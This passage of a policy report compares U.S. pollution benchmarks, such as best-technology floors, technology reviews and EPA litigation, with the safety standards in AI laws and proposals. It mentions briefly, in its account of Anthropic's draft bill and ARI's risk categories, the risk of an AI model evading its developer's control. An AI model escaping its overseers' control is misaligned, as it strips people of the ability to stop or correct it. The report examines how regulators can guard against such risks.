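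A uniform standard can waste money when some plants can remove pollution more cheaply than others. If a rule makes each of two plants remove 100 pounds of a pollutant, at $1 a pound for the first plant and $5 a pound for the second, the total cost is $600. If the first plant removed all 200 pounds at the same price per pound, the cost would be $200.

Some defenders of the Clean Water Act reject the idea that extra treatment can be a waste. Van Putten and Jackson (1986), in *The Dilution of the Clean Water Act*, stress that the Act's goal was to end all discharges by 1985. On this view, removing a pound of pollution is a gain even if the river could have absorbed it. That is a reply to people who think the water is already clean enough, but not to the example of the two plants, where the cheaper arrangement removes the same number of pounds for a third of the money. The example assumes, though,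 that both plants' pollution harms the same people. If the plants are on different rivers, the cheaper arrangement would leave one river dirtier.

The rules' actual costs are better documented. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Cost Estimates of the Cluster Rule*, Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2014) found that EPA's forecast of mills' capital costs was 30 to 100 percent too high, depending on the baseline year. They listed several possible reasons, including flexible ways to comply, site-specific limits and mill closures, but said they could only speculate about which mattered most.

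EPA also overestimated how much the rule would cut toxic air pollution. Fraas and Egorenkov suspect that EPA overstated mills' initial emissions, which could explain both errors, because a mill that has already cleaned up has less pollution left to cut and needs to spend less. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

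*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than EPA had expected. This is partly because EPA often bases its cost forecast on technologies that some firms already use, but other firms will adopt those technologies only if they are the cheapest way to meet the limit. Companies also have more reason to challenge a forecast that is too low than one that is too high.

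The sample provides limited evidence about best-performer rules. Only three of the 13 rules are MACT standards, and 11 of the 28 studies concern one program that let power plants trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide.

Costs below the forecast weaken the claim that these rules are ruinously expensive. They don't show that the rules were good value, because a tradable permit might have achieved the same cuts for less. Even *Technology-based standards*, a treatise chapter by Miller, Powers and colleagues that defends the method as "profoundly pragmatic," concedes that it has probably required some treatment that clean water did not need. The charge of waste is therefore right in principle, but nobody seems to have a solid estimate of how much more the standards in this report cost than permits would have.

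### Did firms invent anything?

Miller and colleagues argue that limits on results encourage invention, because a firm that finds a cheaper way to comply keeps the savings. Firms often comply in unexpected ways, which fits this argument. But a cheaper way to meet the same limit does not cut pollution further, and the limit gives a firm that already complies no reason to do so.

Most of the evidence on cleaner technology comes from studies of the paper industry that Gray and Shadbegian summarize. Popp and Hafner (2008) compared patents with dioxin regulations in Canada, Finland, Japan, Sweden and the United States. They found that public pressure to use less chlorine drove innovation before any government had issued regulations. Patent dates make it fairly clear that the inventions came first, though inventors may have expected regulation to follow the public's concern.

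Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003) studied chlorine factories. The Cluster Rule reduced demand for chlorine, some factories closed, and the share of the remaining factories that used a cleaner process rose. Closures can raise that share even if no factory adopts the cleaner process. If 50 of 100 factories use it and 20 of the other 50 close, the share rises from 50 to 62.5 percent.

Uncertainty about a coming rule can also delay investment. Maynard and Shortle (2001) found that paper mills had an incentive to wait before buying cleaner technology, because they could not undo the investment and did not know what would happen. Public pressure, however, made mills more likely to adopt it.

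Mills that installed cleaner technology early had reason to regret it. EPA's 1993 proposal would have forced certain mills to stop bleaching with elemental chlorine and to expand their use of oxygen delignification, which uses oxygen to remove more of the lignin (the substance that binds wood fibers) before bleaching. The final rule did not require the oxygen process, and some companies then asked EPA to reward their mills that had already installed it. EPA did offer mills three more years to comply if they joined a voluntary program for advanced technology, but only four joined.

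These studies support the claim that the standards did little to produce new technology, but they are less clear about the reason. The mills Maynard and Shortle studied were waiting to see what the rules would be, whereas the inventor Ackerman and Stewart describe keeps quiet to stop the rules from getting stricter. A regulator could shorten the wait by deciding faster, but that would not remove an inventor's reason to keep quiet.

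### Can regulators write and enforce them?

The defenders' main claim has better support. By March 1995, less than five years after Congress changed the method, EPA had issued nine MACT standards covering 20 source categories, a much faster rate than before 1990. It was still behind schedule, having covered only about 11 percent of its 174 categories when the law required a quarter by November 1994.

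The EPA Office of Inspector General examined how EPA wrote a few of these rules. The rule for makers of magnetic tape covered fewer than 30 plants and caused little controversy, and it took about four years. The refinery rule took four and a half years, even under a court order. Large refiners already had advanced controls, and small ones protested that EPA had left them out of its first questionnaire. The best-performer method made the rules easier to write, but courts also had to force EPA to write them. An agency official told the auditors that EPA used to put off decisions when it had only a statutory deadline, and that court-ordered deadlines were much more effective.

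A formula also leaves room for influence. Harrington, Magat and Krupnick (1986) tried to analyze this statistically in *Rules in the Making* by building a mathematical model of agency behavior and testing it on EPA's water pollution limits. Standards can also change a lot between proposal and final rule. The Cluster Rule, for example, covered about 300 mills when proposed in 1993 but only 155 in its final form. EPA also based the final water limits on less strict technology and let mills average their emissions across parts of the plant.

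The auditors also found that EPA had not created a separate category for research and development facilities, although Congress had told it to. Some of these facilities ran full-scale production for long periods. Five of EPA's first nine MACT standards explicitly exempted research and development facilities. These facilities could operate without restriction in states that had no rules of their own.

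Studies of water pollution suggest that enforcement works. According to Gray and Shadbegian, *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement* (Viscusi and Magat, 1990) found that more enforcement led to lower water discharges. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for a water violation cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds the following year, presumably because other firms noticed. These studies show that regulators can enforce a number in a permit. They offer less support for best-performer rules in particular, because an inspector can check a harm-based limit in the same way once it is in the permit.

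### Does it pay to hide a better control?

None of these studies tested whether firms hid better controls from EPA, so Ackerman and Stewart's mechanism remains a plausible theory. Nor did any measure whether companies that sell control equipment profited from stricter limits. Those companies would have an incentive to reveal better controls, since stricter limits bring them customers.

The theory is strongest for a company with many plants, because if the company proves at one plant that a better control works, EPA may require the control at all the others. More than 80 percent of the mills in Gray and Shadbegian's sample belonged to companies with several factories. A company with one plant has less to fear, because it already meets the limit its invention would justify. It may gain if its competitors have to spend money to catch up.

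Firms don't always resist such standards. The auditors found that makers of baker's yeast, an industry of 13 plants and about six companies, supported a MACT standard four years ahead of its deadline. The required improvements could raise their yield and would more than pay for themselves. One company worried that its confidential information might reach a competitor through the state officials who were helping EPA write the rule, so even firms that agree with a regulator can have a reason to withhold data from it.

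The incentive to hide a better control also depends on the benchmark level. In the hypothetical industry of 40 plants, the five cleanest emit 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 pounds per ton. Suppose the best plant invents a control that cuts its emissions from 2 pounds to 1. If EPA bases a BAT limit on the best plant alone, with a variability factor of 1.5, the limit falls from 3 pounds to 1.5. The lower limit applies to the inventor's other plants as well as its competitors'.

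Under the MACT floor, the average of the five falls only from 4 pounds to 3.8. The invention also widens the gap between the best plant and the rest, which raises the variance from 2.5 to 3.7. The upper prediction limit therefore *rises*, from 8.3 pounds to 9.1:

3.8 + 3.747 × √(3.7 × (1/5 + 1/3)) = 3.8 + 5.3 = 9.1 pounds

In this example, the inventor has loosened everyone's limit, including its own. Ackerman and Stewart's objection is therefore much stronger against a limit based on the single best plant than against one based on the average of several.

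## What happens to the benchmark as technology and politics change?

In the hypothetical industry of 40 plants, a better control at the best plant raised everyone's limit from 8.3 pounds per ton to 9.1. That calculation assumed that EPA recalculates the floor after the new control is introduced. But normally EPA calculates a floor from the emissions data it has when it writes the rule, and the limit stays the same until the agency changes it.

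Suppose that over the next ten years the five cleanest plants all halve their emissions, to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 pounds. Their average falls from 4 pounds to 2, and EPA's formula would now give a limit of 4.2. The legal limit is still 8.3, so a plant that emits 7 pounds complies without doing anything.

Congress expected limits to go out of date and told EPA to review them:

| Review | How often | When EPA must tighten the limit |
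|---|---|---|
| Technology review, Clean Air Act section 112(d)(6) | At least every eight years | When a revision is "necessary," given new practices, processes and controls |
| Residual risk review, Clean Air Act section 112(f)(2) | Once, within eight years of the first standard | When the remaining risk leaves less than an "ample margin of safety" |
| Review of industry limits, Clean Water Act sections 301(d) and 304(b) | Every year for the national guidelines, every five years for the limits based on them | When a revision is "appropriate" |

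### Does better technology reset the floor?

A review can change a limit greatly. In 1995 EPA let secondary lead smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old batteries, emit 2.0 milligrams of lead per cubic meter of exhaust. In 2012 it cut the limit by 90 percent, to 0.2 milligrams, and required smelters to enclose the areas where lead dust escapes. Smelters and environmental groups both challenged the new rule, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Association of Battery Recyclers v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

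The environmental groups argued that a revised limit has to meet a newly calculated floor. The court had rejected that reading in 2008 and followed its earlier decision. It also let EPA consider cost. Section 112(d)(6) doesn't mention cost, but the court reasoned that the Act bars EPA from considering it only when setting a floor, which EPA was not doing here. The court also accepted EPA's decision, based partly on cost, not to require two more advanced kinds of dust control.

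The smelters argued that EPA could tighten the limit only if public health required it. The court answered that section 112(d)(6) refers to developments in technology, not to health. EPA can therefore tighten a limit simply because better controls have appeared.

Under this ruling, the 12 percent formula binds EPA only when it first sets a limit. Afterward the agency decides how closely to follow the best plants, much as it does when considering a beyond-the-floor standard. In a later case about metal finishing, lawyers argued in an amicus brief, published by the consumer group Public Citizen, that the 2013 ruling conflicts with the statute and that revised standards must also meet the floor. Their reading would make the benchmark move with the industry but would not always make limits stricter. If the best plants improved at very different rates, the allowance for variability could cancel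 out the gain, as in the example with one inventor.

RSR, a smelting company, wanted stricter limits for its competitors and made many of the same arguments as the environmental groups. The court refused to consider RSR's arguments because the Clean Air Act doesn't protect a company's interest in burdening its rivals. Firms with the best controls may know better than anyone what the rest of their industry could achieve, but under this ruling they can't sue for a stricter limit on the ground that it would help them compete.

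### Pollutants that EPA left out

EPA has less discretion when the original standard was incomplete. In 2001 it set limits for the equipment that pulp mills use to recover chemicals and burn waste. More than 100 of these installations emit over 23 million pounds of toxic air pollutants a year, but EPA limited only a few of those pollutants. In 2009, when its first technology review was due, environmental groups petitioned it to limit the others, but it never answered. EPA sent the mills a questionnaire in 2011, and all of them replied. It completed the review only in 2017, after the groups had sued and a court had set a deadline, and it still added no limits for the pollutants it had left out.

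EPA conceded that it had to limit every listed pollutant the mills emit, but argued that the eight-year review covered only existing limits and that a court deadline had left no time for more. A divided D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Louisiana Environmental Action Network v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020). It held that a review must bring the whole standard into line with the Act, and told EPA to set the missing limits.

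EPA has to set those limits using the floor method. A mill may therefore face an old floor for one pollutant and a much newer floor for another that EPA forgot or declined to limit the first time. The newer floor may still rest on old measurements, since the same court let EPA use decade-old data for its 2022 boiler limits.

### One look at the remaining danger

In the residual risk review, EPA must set a further standard if the most exposed person still has an added lifetime cancer risk of at least one in a million. That standard must provide an ample margin of safety, but EPA may consider cost and feasibility in deciding what that requires, so the remaining risk can stay above one in a million.

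EPA has to do a risk review only once. In *Citizens for Pennsylvania's Future v. Wheeler* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020), environmental groups sued over coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking and give off benzene and lead. EPA had tightened the technology-based limits for one type of coke oven equipment in 2005, and the groups argued that this required a second risk review. The court found both sides' readings of the statute reasonable. Citizens can compel EPA to act only where the statute clearly requires it, so the groups lost on this point. EPA may do a second review, but the Act sets no deadline for one and doesn't require one even if scientists later find that a pollutant is more dangerous than they had thought.

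EPA conceded the groups' other three claims. It had not acted on either of the two coke oven categories for 15 years, and it had never done a risk review for one of them. The court noted that within a few years other district courts had found EPA in violation of section 112's deadlines for more than 40 source categories. In practice, EPA often does a review when an environmental group sues and a judge sets a date.

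Frontier AI developers release new models several times a year. Even if regulators finished every eight-year review on time, developers would end up under limits based on safeguards for models they had long since replaced.

### Water limits from the 1970s

EPA has issued national water pollution limits for 59 industries. According to the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, it last updated the limits for 40 of them at least 30 years ago, and 17 of those date from the 1970s. A table in the group's *How EPA is Failing Its Obligations Under the Clean Water Act* (2024) shows that EPA set limits for rubber makers in 1974 and has never revised them. It last revised those for cement plants in 1977, mineral mining (which includes crushed stone) in 1979, oil refineries in 1985, and organic chemicals and plastics in 1993.

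An old limit isn't necessarily weak, because treatment in some industries may not have improved much. Neither the count nor EPA's method of choosing which limits to revise shows how many industries are in that position. For its 2023 plan, EPA first ranked the 59 industries by the concentration of pollutants in their wastewater. It then looked more closely at the top seven, and at landfills because of public comments about PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. When EPA later ranked the industries by the total amount of pollution they discharged, the order was very different, but it kept its original choices.

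Neither ranking reflected whether better treatment had become available. Both relied on reports that plants file under their permits. These reports contain little about pollutants that the permits don't limit, and they don't cover plants that discharge to city sewage works. EPA's *Effluent Guidelines Plan* puts the number of plants discharging to sewage works at 129,000, compared with about 40,000 that discharge directly, so the rankings left out roughly three-quarters of the facilities.

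GAO, Congress's auditor, had criticized this approach a decade earlier. Its *Water Pollution* (2012) recommended that EPA use more information on treatment technology. According to GAO, EPA considered such data too difficult to obtain during the first screening.

In *Waterkeeper Alliance v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), environmental groups challenged EPA's decisions on pollution limits for seven industries, including refineries, fertilizer makers and organic chemical plants. The Ninth Circuit held that EPA must review every limit and decide whether to revise it. The court said EPA need not revise every outdated limit, since its staff is limited and it may start where it can cut the most pollution. But EPA had to consider new technology, plants that discharge into city sewers and pollutants with no limit, and it had not done so properly. The court sent the decisions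 back for EPA to reconsider or explain.

One of the seven, plastics molding, suggests that some of the old limits are weak. EPA's review found signs that this industry's limits were less strict than they could have been and that its plants discharged pollutants the limits didn't cover. The agency still set the industry aside because it expected revising other limits to reduce pollution more.

The ruling lets environmental groups challenge a poor explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that any limit will change. The court gave EPA more time to ask for a rehearing in November 2025, according to Inside EPA's *9th Circuit punts rehearing deadline for ELG revision ruling* (2025).

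Even a nearly finished revision can fail. EPA last revised its limits for meat and poultry plants in 2004, and a consent decree required it to complete new ones by the summer of 2025. In September 2025 it announced that it would not issue them. Environmental and animal welfare groups challenged that decision in the Ninth Circuit, in a petition published by the environmental law organization Earthjustice (2025).

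### The rule against weakening permits

The Clean Water Act also restricts how far an official can loosen a plant's permit. Where EPA has not issued a national limit for a discharge, the permit writer sets a limit for that plant based on their judgment of what the best technology can achieve. Section 402(o), which Congress added in 1987, bars the permit writer from relaxing that limit later just because EPA has issued a more lenient national one. There are exceptions, such as when the owner has substantially altered the plant, or has installed the required treatment and run it properly but still can't meet the limit. A renewed permit can't be weaker than the national limit then in force.

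Suppose a permit limits a plant to 10 milligrams per liter of some pollutant and EPA later sets a national limit of 15. The plant normally has to keep meeting 10, while a competitor with no earlier limit has to meet only 15. The rule therefore preserves the limits individual plants already had to meet, but it doesn't stop EPA from weakening a national limit or postponing one that permit writers have not yet applied.

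### The mercury rule, tightened and restored

EPA's position on regulating toxic air pollution from power plants has shifted with recent administrations, as *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (National Law Review, 2026) describes. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate these emissions at all. In 2020 EPA concluded that regulating them was not "appropriate and necessary," the Act's test for power plants. It reversed that conclusion in 2023 and tightened the limits in 2024.

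The 2024 MATS rule lowered the limit on filterable particles, the proxy for toxic metals other than mercury, and required plants to monitor particles continuously (Hart-Curran, 2026, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*). It also tightened the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal.

EPA repealed these changes in February 2026 and put the savings at $670 million (EPA 2026). JD Supra's *EPA Rolls Back Power Plant Air Toxics Updates* explains that EPA decided the 2024 limits had not been "necessary" under section 112(d)(6), because they cost too much for the pollution they removed and because the data behind the lignite limit were thin.

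The 2013 lead smelter ruling lets EPA consider cost in a technology review, and the agency used cost to justify undoing its own review. If the 2024 limits had been a recalculated floor, EPA could not lawfully have used cost as a reason to drop them. EPA still can't use cost to loosen the 2012 mercury limit of 1.2 pounds for most coal units, because that limit is the original floor, rounded up. The 4.0-pound limit for low-grade coal is stricter than the floor, so it has less protection.

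Power plants are therefore back under limits that EPA derived from data it collected in 2010. Earthjustice, which is suing over the repeal, claims in *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants* that most plants had already met the 2024 limits or were on track to, and that many needed only to tune up existing equipment. That claim is consistent with EPA's estimate of the savings if a minority of plants faced most of the cost.

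Environmental groups and a coalition led by Illinois filed separate challenges in the D.C. Circuit in March 2026, and the court combined them. The National Law Review expects the main dispute to be over benefits. EPA put a dollar value on the savings to power companies but not on the harm to health, and it gave little weight to the reductions in other pollutants that come with cutting toxic metals. The cases were still pending in June.

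### Exemptions by presidential order

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act provides a faster way to suspend a limit. The President may exempt a plant from any toxic air standard under section 112, including one set at the floor, for up to two years after finding that the technology to comply is not available and that an exemption serves national security. The President may also renew the exemption.

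In April and July 2025, President Trump exempted 71 coal plants from the 2024 mercury rule. Mealey's puts this at nearly one-third of the country's coal-fired plants (*EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo*, 2026). Earthjustice, which represents groups that sued over the exemptions, objects that many of these plants had already shown they could meet the limits. If so, it is hard to see how the technology needed to meet them was unavailable to those plants.

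No court has settled the question. After EPA repealed the 2024 rule, the government argued that the suit was moot because the plants no longer needed an exemption. The district court had put the case on hold, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to Mealey's *Petitions Challenging EPA MATS Rule Repeal Consolidated In D.C. Appeals Court* (2026). If the judge accepts the government's argument, a later President could use the exemption power again without any ruling on what "not available" means.

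### Later deadlines

EPA can also leave a limit in place and give firms longer to meet it. In 2024 it told coal-fired power plants to stop discharging three kinds of wastewater by the end of 2029. One was coal ash leachate, for which EPA had tried in 2015 to keep its 1982 standard, based on settling ponds. National Law Review's *EPA Extends ELG Deadlines, Increases Compliance Flexibility* describes a rule that took effect in March 2026 and moved the deadline to the end of 2034, 52 years after EPA first based these plants' limits on ponds.

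EPA gave several reasons for the delay, including that the equipment might not be available by 2029 and that plants needed more time to recover what they had recently spent to meet its 2020 limits. The second reason could apply to almost any industry. Each time a regulator tightens a limit, the firms that met the previous one have new equipment to pay off, and so a reason to ask for a delay.

Units that plan to stop burning coal by 2034 can stay under the 2020 limits, and the rule also extends the deadline for choosing this option from 2025 to the end of 2031. Owners can switch between the two sets of requirements. In its *Petition for Review* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked the Ninth Circuit to review the extension.

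In May 2026, EPA went further and proposed to drop some national requirements for leachate that escapes from ash sites and let permit writers set limits plant by plant, according to Wastewater Digest's *EPA proposes revised steam electric wastewater discharge limits*. EPA estimates that this would cut the cost of generating electricity by up to $1.1 billion a year. If the proposal becomes final, each state's permit writers will again have to judge what the best technology is, at least for this leachate.

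Iron and steel mills have had a similar extension for toxic air pollutants. EPA said the original deadlines were impracticable. At a hearing in May 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel appeared divided over whether the delay was lawful (Foretek 2026, *EPA Faces Skepticism Over Steel Mill Rule Deadline Delay*).

### New suits over incinerators and cement kilns

Industry also sues when EPA completes a review. Foretek (2026) reported in August that a cement industry group had asked the D.C. Circuit to review EPA's new rule from its technology review of plants that burn hazardous waste, alleging that the rule may violate the Clean Air Act. The court threw out the floors for this same class of incinerators and kilns in 2001.

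Another D.C. Circuit case concerns incinerators for which EPA has set no standard. Two environmental groups say Congress meant EPA to regulate every type of incinerator and the agency has refused to do so for 25 years. Dreid (2026) reports that the court will decide whether this violates the Act. A technology review can't help with these incinerators, because EPA has to issue a standard before it can review one.

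## Which benchmark do AI laws and proposals use now?

Most of the main AI laws and bills require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, usually called a framework. The plan sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. None of the laws or bills has a formula like the Clean Air Act's 12 percent. Some require the plan to meet a certain standard, but several do not.

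| Instrument | What sets the level | Closest benchmark | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A "state-of-the-art" framework | Best performer | In use, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | "Industry-consensus best practices" | Median, loosely | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | The developer's own framework | None | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, framework duty | "Widely-accepted" best practices | Median, loosely | House bill |
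| FRONTIER Act, outside review | Benefits must "outweigh" catastrophic risk | None (harm-based) | House bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of mass harm | None (harm-based) | Private draft |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Risk-based federal standards | None (harm-based) | Outline |
| ARI's blueprint | The regulator's "independent judgment" | Can exceed the best performer | Proposal |
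| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | Partly, what rivals do | Can fall toward the weakest rival | Company policy |

### Three state laws

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine state, international and industry approaches and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, reduce them, and publish the framework. In the United States, the strictest bills failed, and the ones that became law matched what companies were already doing.

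California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices." A consensus practice needs wide acceptance, so a safeguard that only one company uses would not count. That puts the benchmark somewhere near the median firm. The duty is also weaker than a limit set at the median would be, because developers only have to explain how they take the consensus into account.

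If water law worked like SB 53, each paper mill would publish its own wastewater plan and the state would penalize it for departing from that plan. A mill that promised very clean water would run a greater legal risk than one that promised little. SB 53 gives AI developers the same incentive to promise little, though a very weak framework may damage a company's reputation.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have a similar structure, and CSIS describes both as light-touch. SB 315 goes further by requiring outside evaluation, a requirement that lawmakers removed from the California and New York bills before passing them. An outside evaluator makes it harder for a company to misreport what it does, but the evaluator still needs a benchmark to compare the company with.

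California may start setting baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving this to the companies. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts propose that the state set these standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to shut down a model immediately in an emergency. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that contained a shutdown provision, and none of the state laws passed since then includes one.

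### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework.

"State of the art" ordinarily means the best that a field knows how to do, so it points to the best performer, or to a better method if researchers have shown that one works but no company has adopted it yet. Of the rules now in use, the Code's standard is the closest to the Clean Water Act's BAT. But EPA turns BAT into a published number, while under the Code each company first judges what the state of the art is, and the EU's AI Office has to dispute that judgment case by case.

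The Code also allows comparisons between models. A developer can skip some of the work, including evaluation by outside experts, if it can show that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The reference model does not have to be the safest one available. The comparison affects only how much testing the developer must do, so it does not lower the safeguards the Code calls for.

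### The FRONTIER Act's two tests

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed together. Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds duties as they grow:

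| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework, and hire an auditor to check that the company follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

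The second tier resembles SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Under Secretary would then review every year. Those requirements could become a real floor, but the bill lists the subjects they must cover without saying how strict they should be. An Under Secretary could therefore set them at the level of the best developer or the worst.

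According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), verifiers in the third tier would instead judge a company against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The definition does not depend on what other companies do.

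Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes even if a rival uses a $10 million safeguard that would cut the chance to 0.1 percent. A best-performer rule would require that safeguard. Suppose a less useful model is expected to bring $500 million in benefits and carries an expected loss of $1 billion. It fails even if its safeguards are the best in the industry.

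The test can therefore be much weaker or much stricter than a best-performer standard, depending on how useful the model is. It allows the most risk from the most useful models, which will often be the most capable ones. A verifier would also have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, the kind of problem that delayed EPA's toxic air program before 1990.

Each applicant for a verifier's license would propose a plan with its own methods and benchmarks. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete or if models the verifier had approved proved not to be acceptably safe. Verifiers would report at least every six months.

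Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, sees this flexibility as the bill's greatest virtue. He argues that standards Congress wrote into law today would soon be out of date, and that verifiers would compete for a reputation for rigorous work. But the developer chooses its verifier and can replace a strict one. The D.C. Circuit struck down a similar choice when EPA let each brick kiln pick its own measure of mercury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threat of losing a license would have to provide the check that the court provided there.

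King also points out two gaps. A company that spent far more than $10 billion on AI but had no revenue would escape the third tier, because the bill sets minimums for both spending and revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing could no longer be covered by the law at all.

After assessing adequacy, verifiers would recommend corrective action, and regulations would determine when that action becomes mandatory. If a model posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, initially for up to 45 days. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, said outside testers can't change how companies behave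 without other tools. The article also reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

### Limits tied to harm alone

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill among members of Congress. The text is not public, but CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report on its contents. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

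Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that developers would have to test models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside evaluation. As described in these accounts, the draft sets no level that a developer's safeguards must reach, only a trigger for stopping the most dangerous models. The trigger resembles the harm-based water law used before 1972, except that it could apply before any harm occurred. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

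Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30, when he published an outline of possible legislation that would include mandatory safety thresholds companies must meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These thresholds could set a level for safeguards, but they would depend on how safe a model is, not on what other developers achieve.

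Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-part framework on October 7. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. The framework goes further than Anthropic's draft because its standards would apply before any emergency. It leaves NIST to decide how strict they are, and the agency would probably look first at the leading developers to learn which safeguards are possible.

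Meanwhile, the executive branch has restricted models without any published benchmark. On June 12, 2026, it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Companies cannot prepare for an unpublished limit, and the public cannot tell whether the government applied the same limit to everyone.

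### A floor that only rises

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the most detailed answer to the benchmark question, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards that every covered developer's framework must meet. The proposal would cover companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with one based on what models can do.

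Each framework would have to cover five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- autonomy, which includes loss of control

For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for it, why those tests suffice, at what point it must respond, and when it would notify the government. The regulator could add risks to the list but not remove any. The duties would also apply to models used only inside the company, since a model can be dangerous before anyone outside can access it.

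Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would set the standards after the first round of frameworks and update them periodically. It would draw on developers' published commitments and research, technical analysis by a federal testing center, independent research, and combined inspection results. ARI rejects both benchmarks that US pollution law uses and would have the regulator exercise its own judgment "rather than averaging industry custom or defaulting to industry best practices."

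The regulator would still consider what developers have already achieved. In ARI's words, "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it." If one company demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle, as EPA can when it reviews a limit under the Clean Air Act. But the regulator could also require safeguards that no developer had shown to be possible. This matches the last row of the scale for the ten invented paper mills, where no mill complies. Cost plays no role in setting the floor under the blueprint.

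The floor could also never drop below a level already set. The Clean Water Act has a rule against weakening permits, and ARI would apply the same principle to the national standard itself. The regulator could still relax a technical requirement if advances in safety research made that possible without shrinking the public's margin of safety. For example, if a cheaper filter stopped as many dangerous requests as an expensive one, the regulator could stop requiring the expensive one.

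To apply this rule, the regulator would have to compare safety margins from one cycle to the next, even though the models and the dangers would have changed. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests may leave a smaller margin on next year's model if that model gives better help to the people who get through. ARI doesn't explain how to make the comparison. The floor would also expire with the law after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress's auditor, GAO, would review each part of the program before then.

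Government examiners would check two things. One is whether the developer follows its framework, and the other is whether the framework meets the federal standards. Private verifiers could eventually take over much of the first task, in three phases:

| Phase | Who checks that a developer follows its framework |
|---|---|
| 1 | The government alone |
| 2 | The government and one private verifier, which the developer chooses |
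| 3 | Two private verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one by the government |

The government would always do the second task itself, and it would do some of the examinations in every phase. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap how much of a verifier's income could come from any one developer. These rules address the weakness in the FRONTIER Act, under which the company picks and pays the firm that judges it.

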